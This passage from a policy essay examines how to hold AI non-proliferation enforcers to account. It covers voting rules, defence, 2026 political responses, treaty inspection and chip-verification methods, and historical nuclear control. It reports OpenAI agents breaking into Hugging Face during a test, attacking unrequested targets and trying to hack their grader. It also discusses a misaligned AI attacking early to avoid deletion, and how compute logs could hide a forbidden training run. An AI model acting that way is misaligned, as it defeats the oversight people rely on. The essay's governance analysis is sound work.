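In Critch's description, the institutions mostly divide the work of designing, building and installing the network. That might make the network more reliable and less alarming, but it would not limit anyone's power unless they also shared the decision to use it. Advanced AI chips, for example, are designed in the United States and made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, yet under the licensing rule of November 2026 the US government alone decides whether an Indonesian company may buy them to rent to a Chinese customer.

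The opposite arrangement would be safer. One contractor could build and maintain every emitter, but firing any of them would require codes from India, Brazil and the European Union. That would limit the contractor's power, unless it had built in a way around the codes.

How much a shared decision limits power depends on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies review each alarm separately, and each misjudges it 10% of the time, whether the alarm is real or false. Suppose also that each body has a 5% chance of being controlled by somebody who wants to misuse the network or protect a violator.

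| Who has to agree before the emitters fire | A false alarm leads to an attack | A real rogue AI escapes | Captured bodies could fire by themselves | Captured bodies could block a justified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% | 0.01% | 14% |

With 88 false alarms a year, there would be about 24 mistaken attacks a year if any one body could fire, two or three if two had to agree, and one every 11 years if all three had to. Someone who mainly fears extinction will want any one body to be able to fire, while someone who mainly fears tyranny will want all three to have to agree. The compromise of requiring two to agree still leaves a 2.8% chance of missing a real rogue AI, which is high if one is enough to kill everyone.

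These figures assume that the three bodies decide independently. If all of them relied on the same detector, they would often be wrong together. If two of them answered to the same government, that government could in practice fire alone under the rule in the middle row.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses both extreme rules, requiring unanimity to rule on violations but letting a single member decide on a military strike. The most destructive power in the treaty therefore requires the least agreement. The strike rule prevents a violator from vetoing an attack on its own data centres, but it also means that every new member would add another government that could strike by mistake.

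Shared decisions also take longer, as Bensinger feared. Letting a single body take reversible steps on its own could reduce the delay. One body might be allowed to cut a data centre's internet connection for 48 hours, for example, while destroying its chips would require two bodies to agree. The AI might already have copied itself elsewhere before the connection was cut, but cutting it early would make that harder, and doing so by mistake would do much less harm than destroying the chips by mistake.

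### Strengthening defence instead

Another way to limit an enforcer's power is to reduce the need for enforcement. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, better ventilation and secure software. Buterin thinks freedom survives more easily where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its independence and local self-government.

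Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, although they expect AI to be far less revolutionary than Buterin does. They also argue that non-proliferation makes society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few companies and on a barrier that fails completely once a single capable model leaks.

Defence spreads decisions about as widely as possible. A hospital can patch its own servers without asking an international inspector, and nobody can use those patches to seize global power. If defence works, it concentrates power much less than any enforcer would.

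Steve Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what is needed, and those AGIs may lack the resources. In some cases the only adequate defence would be to prevent the bad AGI from existing. He does not think better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience is likely to solve these problems.

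Byrnes considers the remaining options extreme. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI and relying on a friendly AGI that does not let people correct it. Such an AGI would be less accountable than most human enforcers, since nobody could remove it even if everyone agreed that it had made a mistake.

Scher and colleagues warn that defence may never catch up with some attacks, and engineered diseases are the usual example. Better ventilation would help against many such diseases, but installing it everywhere would take years, whereas an attacker needs only one disease and one opportunity.

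The dispute is partly about how many attacks there would be. If *n* unsafe AI projects each launch one attack and defences stop a share *d* of them, about *n*(1 − *d*) get through. With 20 attacks and defences that stop 95%, one gets through on average. Either improving the defences to 99% or preventing 16 of the projects would cut this to 0.2. The two approaches can therefore partly replace each other, and a society with good defences could manage with a weaker enforcer. But if a single success kills everyone, even 0.2 is far too many, and neither approach is likely to be enough alone.

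Early attacks by misaligned AIs might be weak, which would give defenders time to practise. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a misaligned AI might attack before it was strong enough to win. The AI might expect its owners to delete it and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might want something less than total control, or overestimate its own abilities. Failed attacks would help Critch too, because they would give outsiders evidence while there was still time to use it.

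### What outsiders did with the evidence in 2026

Critch expected alarming evidence to win over outsiders. Such evidence arrived by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system grading them.

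Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as advocates of resilience would hope. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Defence was already getting harder by the end of the year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also said AI had helped somebody force Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

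In August, the US government met the leading AI companies behind closed doors to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Critch wanted outsiders to help write the rules, but the smaller developers were not able to read them.

Amodei's call for a slowdown followed in September. He proposed three steps:

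1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other steps need many actors, so the plan is a fair example of a pivotal process. It is a modest one, because Amodei wanted to slow progress rather than stop it.

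His rivals were more supportive than a model of AI development as a race would predict. Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both agreed with him, and that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, after security incidents of its own. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed deliberate pacing but warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown and said companies already had strong reasons to make their systems safe.

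The second step requires more than agreement among chief executives, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that the US government might have to issue waivers. Antitrust laws exist because companies that coordinate usually do so at everyone else's expense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Some executives and investors also suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller ones out.

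President Trump could have granted the waivers. Instead, Business Day reports, he blamed "very negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Ten days after the essay, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same day, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, called for UN members to explore an international institution (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain levels of capability.

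That institution would be much closer to shared enforcement than anything the companies proposed. But the countries asked only to explore it, and neither the United States nor China, whose companies lead the field, supported it. WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI risks and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. These steps are useful, but small enough that neither side had to give anything up.

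On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House "Accord on Super Intelligence", using the term Trump now wants officials to use for all AI. They included Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of checks, from a company's own controls to a committee of its board, and adds that Trump called the accord "morally binding" although it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more bluntly summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

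In November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promised some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

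Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes his demand for "independent and credible oversight". By then 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. France's President Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the Call's principles before selling in a country's market. This was the most practical suggestion of the month, because a group of large markets could pressure Google or Meta without Washington's consent. It would do less to stop a secret project, because such a project doesn't need access to those markets.

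Burnham made Britain's proposal on 30 November, calling for the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's aims, which include human control, openness about risks and incidents, and checks by independent experts. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long.

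| Step | Who has agreed | What makes them keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI to match it | Their reputations |
| US–China talks and incident channel | Both governments | Each side's interest in hearing from the other |
| White House accord | Executives of six companies | Nothing in law, though it may shape later rules |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders by late November | Nothing yet, unless countries tie it to market access |
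| UN framework | Nobody so far | It does not exist yet |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody so far | It does not exist yet |

None of these steps is legally binding. Amodei seems to have concluded that promises were not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following such a law voluntarily, but it can stop at any time.

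Critch was right that evidence would bring in outsiders. Within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, many governments, the UN and several rival companies had asked for some kind of restraint. But he was counting on outsiders who were both neutral and influential. Canada and Norway are fairly neutral, but they cannot stop a training run in Texas or Shenzhen. The US government can stop the one in Texas, but it isn't neutral because it wants American companies to win.

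Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments therefore fits the American response better than the rest of the world's. Five months is also very little time for a treaty, though it may be a long time in AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believed, with some uncertainty, that on the present course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

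The process has not yet created an enforcer, which is the main reason it has not concentrated power in one. Each company still decides for itself whether its next model is safe to build. This spreads the decision over several institutions, but all of them are competing to build the technology they are supposed to restrain. Guterres warned in Barbados that power was already passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

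## Rules and technical means for holding enforcers to account

A treaty that creates an enforcer can provide for oversight and still leave all the power in one office. Holding the enforcer to account depends on who writes the rules, who inspects, what the inspectors learn, who authorises force, and who can end the arrangement. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues settle most of these matters by having the United States and China monitor each other.

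### Who writes the rules

In the draft, a governing council of the two countries sets policy, and a technical body works out the details. The council appoints the head of the technical body, the Director-General, for a four-year term that can be renewed once, and can dismiss them. Council members fund the technical body's regular budget, and either country can veto its decisions.

These rules make it hard for a Director-General to become a ruler, but they also leave the office with little independence. Both governments must agree to dismiss a Director-General, who could therefore risk displeasing one of them but not both.

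Exemptions are probably the easiest power to abuse. The technical body may exempt work that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even from the ban on large training runs. This is sensible, because a rigid ban would stop a lot of harmless work. But an official who can approve one company's model in a week and leave its competitor's waiting for a year can trade quick approval for favours. Publishing every exemption with its reasons would help, but the draft does not require that.

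A legislature could keep control of the definitions instead. According to CongressDocket, US Senate bill 2938 covers AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the energy secretary could adopt a different definition only if Congress approved. This would prevent officials from extending their own powers by changing the definition. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a one-year wait for a vote in effect makes the limit three times as loose. The draft treaty's 30-day emergency changes avoid this delay, but they would restrain the enforcer more if only an elected body could extend them.

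### Who inspects

The technical body coordinates routine monitoring, while the United States and China each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence services. For short-notice inspections, the requesting country and the inspected country must both approve the inspectors. This makes the team hard for one government to misuse, because if an inspector invented a violation in Shenzhen, colleagues whom China had accepted and who had seen the same machines could contradict the claim.

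But either founder could use its vote on the council to block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft also allows no more than 20 such inspections a year in any one country. This protects a country from harassment, but a violator might count on the inspectors running out of visits.

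Either the American or the Chinese inspector can also refuse permission for a medium-sized training run. A hospital in Seoul could therefore be prevented from training a model because of an unrelated dispute between the United States and China. South Korea could complain, but the complaint would go to the council, where both of those governments sit.

Adding a third inspector from a country with no leading AI company would be an easy improvement, especially if a refusal required the agreement of two of the three inspectors and a written technical reason.

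### What the inspectors learn

An inspector who reads all of a company's code will notice a forbidden training run, but will also learn the company's trade secrets. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the chips are doing something forbidden. Checking only large groups of chips keeps inspectors away from most people's computers, and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to reveal less about the chips that are checked.

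One method is to account for computing time. The owner logs what every chip did, and inspectors check that the unaccounted hours are too few for a forbidden run. If each H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for just over 96% of them. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 99.6%. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, though they credit Mauricio Baker and colleagues with progress on it. Baker's group published a six-layer verification scheme in 2025. Several layers are useful because someone who falsifies the log may still have to get past the cameras and the staff.

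Inspectors can check the log by re-running a sample of the work. If the owner has hidden a forbidden run behind 300 false entries, and inspectors re-run a random 1% of all entries, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The other 99% of the owner's work stays private. An owner who hid the run behind one long entry would have only a 1% chance of being caught, so the rules would have to split the log into short entries of similar size. The re-running also has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one yet.

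Another method needs no access to the owner's code. Inspectors divide the chips into groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A chatbot's answers are text, so they fit through a slow connection. Training a large model across many groups is much harder, because the groups have to keep exchanging corrections to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange transfers 200 gigabytes, which takes about five and a half hours at 10 megabytes a second. At that rate, 100,000 exchanges would take 63 years.

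A training method that sent 500 times less data would cut this to about six and a half weeks, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on training across scattered sites. The groups also have to be small, because at the speed above, 128 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by themselves in three months.

The most private option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor compares the chip's memory with the job the owner declared, and could be programmed to report only whether they match. But whoever writes its software could issue an update that makes it report much more. Requiring both governments, and perhaps a third, to sign every update would reduce that risk.

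| Method | What outsiders learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Where the chips are, and whatever is visible in the building | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever people tell them | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | How the chips are connected | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that protect their secret keys better |
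| Re-running a sample of the work | Part of the work, inside a trusted data centre | Still research |
| Testing a model in a sealed part of a chip | The test results but not the model | Basic versions are close, but a determined state might break them |
| Tamper-resistant processor on each chip | Whether the work matches the declaration | Still research; one version might take under two years to design and test |

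Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in 2024, when most of the methods they studied still needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips. They thought mechanisms that could withstand a capable state would realistically take two to five more years, although adding them to existing chips might then take only one or two.

Intrusive inspection methods are ready before more private ones. An enforcer that started soon would have to put people and cameras in data centres, and it might not want to give them up when more private methods became available. The rules could set a date after which inspectors must use the more private methods or publicly explain why they cannot.

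The draft treaty is not entirely consistent about secrecy. Its technical body may ask for copies of models trained under supervision, including the finished ones. One article says members will get access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees. Another says the technical body withholds no information from the United States and China. If the second article prevailed, both governments could collect everyone else's medium-sized models.

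Whistleblowers have the same problem, although the draft protects them well on paper. It lets them report anonymously, cancels any contract that forbids them to speak, protects their families, and requires the technical body to keep their identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would be reporting to an organisation that must pass everything it receives to Beijing. If the government then punished the engineer, the council would rule on the complaint, and China could block the ruling. Whistleblowers would be safer if they could report to an office outside both governments' control that passed on the evidence without their names.

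The enforcer's secrecy also needs limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might borrow rules from intelligence agencies, which often need the sender's permission to pass on shared information, potentially even to the bodies that oversee them. Under such rules, nobody might be allowed to answer the questions of a parliament investigating an abuse.

The enforcer's AI needs limits too, since software could search the monitoring data for political opponents as easily as for training runs. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI to monitor or target people inside the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual. Under a similar rule, an enforcer could let software scan data centres for forbidden work but would need a warrant to search for a named person.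 The searches would have to leave records that the enforcer could not erase, so that others could check them. Slotkin's bill is weak on this point because its public notices can leave the important details to secret annexes.

### Who authorises force

The draft treaty lets a single member attack and leaves the council to review the attack afterwards. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and nobody may use it as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines to encourage members to wait for a ruling before attacking, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself.

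A second approval before the attack would be a stronger check. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s might be in a member country that has no seat on the council. One night its cameras go offline for six hours, and afterwards the building's power use looks like training. The owner might attribute both to a cooling repair followed by a test of the machines at full load.

If a single director decides, the case could be over in a day. The analysts think a violation is likely, the director finds the owner's explanation unconvincing, and by evening a cyberattack has destroyed the chips. If the owner was telling the truth about a broken pump, the director has destroyed about $300 million of equipment by mistake.

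If a second body has to agree, its analysts start again from the raw data instead of the director's summary. They ask for the repair company's records and want inspectors to enter the building before they decide. This might take two days. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 116 days, so the violator would complete less than 2% of it during the delay. With 100,000 chips, the violator would complete 17% and might also use the time to copy the model elsewhere.

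A hypothetical example shows what the second approval achieves. Of 100 alerts like this one, 20 are real violations. Each reviewer recognises 90% of the real violations but also mistakes 10% of the other 80 alerts for violations.

| Rule | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Two independent bodies must agree | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
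| Two must agree, but the second copies the first half the time | 17.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Two must agree after an inspection that makes each 98% accurate | 19.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

Without the inspection, an independent second approval prevents 7.2 wrongful strikes and lets 1.8 more violations through. It is worthwhile if a missed violation is less than four times as bad as a wrongful strike. When reviewers are equally likely to make either kind of mistake, this break-even number equals the number of false alarms per real violation, here 80/20, or four. If only one alert in 100 were real, a second approval would be worthwhile even if a missed violation were 98 times as bad.

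Most violations would probably not be fatal, and a wrongful strike on a nuclear power could start a war. If a missed violation has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and a wrongful strike has a 0.1% chance of starting an equally bad war, the ratio is ten. One authority would then do better if 20 of the 100 alerts were real, as in the example, and two would do better if only five were. Someone who thinks that any missed violation kills everyone would find even a ratio of 98 too low.

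The last row is much better than the others on both counts. When there is time for an inspection, requiring one does more good than any voting rule. Unfortunately, the draft lets an accused council member veto the inspection.

Courts are most useful for approving domestic seizures in advance and reviewing foreign strikes afterward. A judge can decide within hours whether police may seize chips from a company in Ohio, as judges already do with search warrants. No judge has similar authority over an American strike in Kazakhstan. The draft treaty does not encourage its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. That court usually takes years, but it could award compensation for a wrongful strike, and a government that expected to pay would have a reason to check its evidence before striking.

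### Who can end the regime

The draft treaty has no expiry date, and either founder could keep the halt going alone.

An expiry date would reverse this, because a single government could then end the halt by refusing to renew the treaty. If the treaty ran for five years at a time and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, it would have a 59% chance of lasting 30 years (0.9<sup>5</sup>). This would protect well against a permanent regime, but if alignment takes 30 years, there would be a 41% chance of the halt ending before superintelligence could be built safely.

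It would be better to let the powers expire at different times. The limits on training could continue indefinitely, while the power to interview researchers or track their jobs lapsed every two years unless legislatures renewed it. Those who wanted to keep that power would then have to show what they had found by using it. An independent scientific panel could also report each year on whether the conditions for ending the halt had been met, and a government that ignored the report would at least be embarrassed.

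Members can also hold an enforcer to account by leaving if it mistreats them. The draft lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", but Scher and colleagues make this hard because a country that left could race to build superintelligence. They also mention stronger barriers to leaving that are not in the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

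### If Washington and Beijing agree

Most of these safeguards depend on the rivalry between the two founding governments and would fail if they made a deal. They could exempt a joint superintelligence project, amend the treaty to suit it, and refuse every request to inspect it. Other members would struggle even to show that the project broke the rules.

Other members would have some ways to find out whether the founders were breaking the rules. Any member may use its own satellites and spies to check compliance, and all members promise not to interfere with these checks or hide their activities. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers, so an engineer from Nevada could take documents to Norway. It is less clear what Norway could do next. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines to the founders, but the founders' existing chips would keep running for years.

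Citizens of the two countries would be in a similar position. Americans could sue their government or vote it out if they learned of the deal, but Chinese citizens have much weaker courts and no competitive national elections. Each government could also ask the other for information about its own troublesome researchers, since both would receive everything the technical body collects.

Giving other countries a share in decisions would help more. Member countries without leading AI companies could elect representatives to a few of the council's seats, and every exemption and amendment could require at least one of those representatives' votes. Countries could also share control of the approvals that keep chips working. If any three of five countries had to renew them, the United States and China could not run a joint project on those chips without a third country's approval. But the other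 three could also switch off American hospitals' AI by withholding approval, which would put the United States in the position that Macron complained about on Europe's behalf.

As Scher and colleagues expect, the two leading countries will probably have an outsized say in any agreement. But the founders will want other countries to sign, particularly those with chip factories or large data centres. Those countries have the most influence before they sign, so they should ask for seats and votes then.

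### A federal department of AI

American legislators have proposed a domestic enforcer with some of the same powers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

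The bill would give one department a lot of power. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill's earlier version, also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

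An advisory board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice but would have no other role. The department itself would write the rules, inspect the models and order them destroyed. As a cabinet department, it would answer to a secretary whom the president could dismiss. A president who wanted to punish one AI company could do much more with this department than the Trump administration did with export controls in June.

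The bill's definitions would give officials a lot of discretion. The early summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the later version covers systems that exceed human ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have caught many existing models lying to their users, so an official could apply that criterion to almost any advanced model. Because the definitions are vague and the penalty is prison, companies would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who interpret them.

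In Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but warns that officials could use the department to favour well-connected companies or promote an ideology. He would rather leave more regulation to the states, because an interest group that captures one state's regulator has not captured the whole country's. This is a good argument for rules on ordinary AI products, where one state's mistake mostly hurts that state, but a poor one for a ban on something that could kill everyone. If each of the 50 states had an independent 2% chance of letting a dangerous project go ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

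Sen. Bernie Sanders makes the opposite complaint about power. In his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". It is largely left to them now. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that under a June executive order, companies share new models with the government before release only if they want to.

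Congress could keep most of the bill and still divide the department's power. One agency could write the rules and another could inspect. Congress could require a judge to approve any order to destroy a system, but allow the system to be disconnected for a few days first in an emergency. It could also let the advisory board publish its advice, so the public could see when the secretary ignored it. These changes are unlikely to matter soon, because the bill was still in committee and, according to the Los Angeles Times, faces long odds in a Republican Congress.

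### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators be permanently "embedded" in the companies and document cases where AI escaped control. He wanted the companies to set this up with the government. He also said that regulating all the leading American developers was the most effective way to slow progress, and in November he outlined a law to do so.

Evaluators working inside an AI company would learn things that monitoring chips or power use could not reveal, such as whether a model had tried to deceive its testers or whether managers had ignored a warning. They would be particularly valuable if the company or its government tried to use the company's models to stop other projects, since they might be the first outsiders to notice.

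The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Anthropic can easily afford to comply with new rules, while a start-up would struggle to. Slower progress would let unprofitable companies spend less on the race without fear of being overtaken. Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss safety. The magazine compares this request to the American railways' lobbying for published prices, which they wanted so that cartel members could catch anyone who secretly charged less.

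The article also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says that METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, got part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic.

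The magazine's best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack against it. Anthropic's safeguards stopped Hugging Face from using Claude to analyse the attack, so it used GLM, an open model with fewer restrictions. If regulation had removed such models, Hugging Face would have had to depend on the large developers for help.

Amodei's company would gain from a slowdown, but OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and somebody has to watch for the next attack. The alternative is to let each company set its own limits, which Casar points out "is not how this works in any other industry". Rules could apply only to very large training runs, which start-ups cannot afford. The magazine objects to such thresholds because a 1930s plan for government-backed cartels also exempted small firms. But that plan was meant to keep prices high, and a start-up that never trains a dangerous model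 would lose little from a rule about dangerous models.

The comparison with railways is partly right. If developers tell each other how they test for deception, they can catch a competitor that skips the tests, which benefits everyone. If they also agree on how fast to improve their products, they are restricting output, as cartels do, even if they sincerely want safety. A public body should therefore set the pace, and no antitrust exemption should cover prices, customers or release dates.

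The conflict of interest is the most convincing charge, and it has a fairly simple remedy. Every large developer could pay into a common fund, which a public office could use to hire evaluators and assign them at random. Evaluators could move to a different company every two years and stay out of industry jobs for a few years after they leave the role. Anthropic would still pay its share but could no longer choose its inspectors or threaten to withdraw their funding.

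The public office's evaluators would know the abilities, weaknesses and unreleased models of every leading developer in the country, which is what a government would need to know if it wanted to take over the best AI for itself. The evaluators should therefore also report to a committee of the legislature that includes the opposition, and they should have the same protection as other whistleblowers if they report the government.

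## What nuclear control and emergency powers show about restraint

Nobody has yet enforced AI non-proliferation, so nobody knows how well safeguards such as joint inspections and expiry dates would hold. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on whether a regime can bind its strongest members, and past emergencies offer some on whether governments give up exceptional powers afterwards.

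### An offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, made the offer in a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It proposed an International Atomic Development Authority and had four main parts:

1. The Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives.
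2. It would license and inspect everything else, such as research reactors. Since nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one would be clear evidence of a violation.
3. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could protect them with its veto in the UN Security Council.
4. The United States would give up its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, as the system of control took effect.

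Baruch opposed a veto because there would be too little time to argue. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Scher and colleagues have the same worry about breakout time, so they let a single member strike before its action is reviewed.

The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press was about the order of its stages. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan, losing little. The Soviet government also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an attack, that openness would weaken the regime, and that the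 Authority would in practice be American.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a nearly opposite proposal, under which countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. This would have required the United States to disarm before it could be sure the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

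A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials supported international control only as long as they had to give up nothing for it. The episode is therefore weak evidence against any particular design.

The debate over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is better evidence about how far a treaty can restrain a great power. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the quarrel over whether countries could veto punishment for violations was almost meaningless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, up to declaring war. Similarly, a perfect voting rule on an AI council would restrain Kazakhstan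 much more than the United States or China.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States and the Soviet Union might have found a bargain more easily in 1946 if their military power had been equal. The United States and China are better placed today, since both have strong AI and could open their data centres to each other on the same day. Amodei's plan to keep a coalition of democracies well ahead would bring back some of the earlier inequality.

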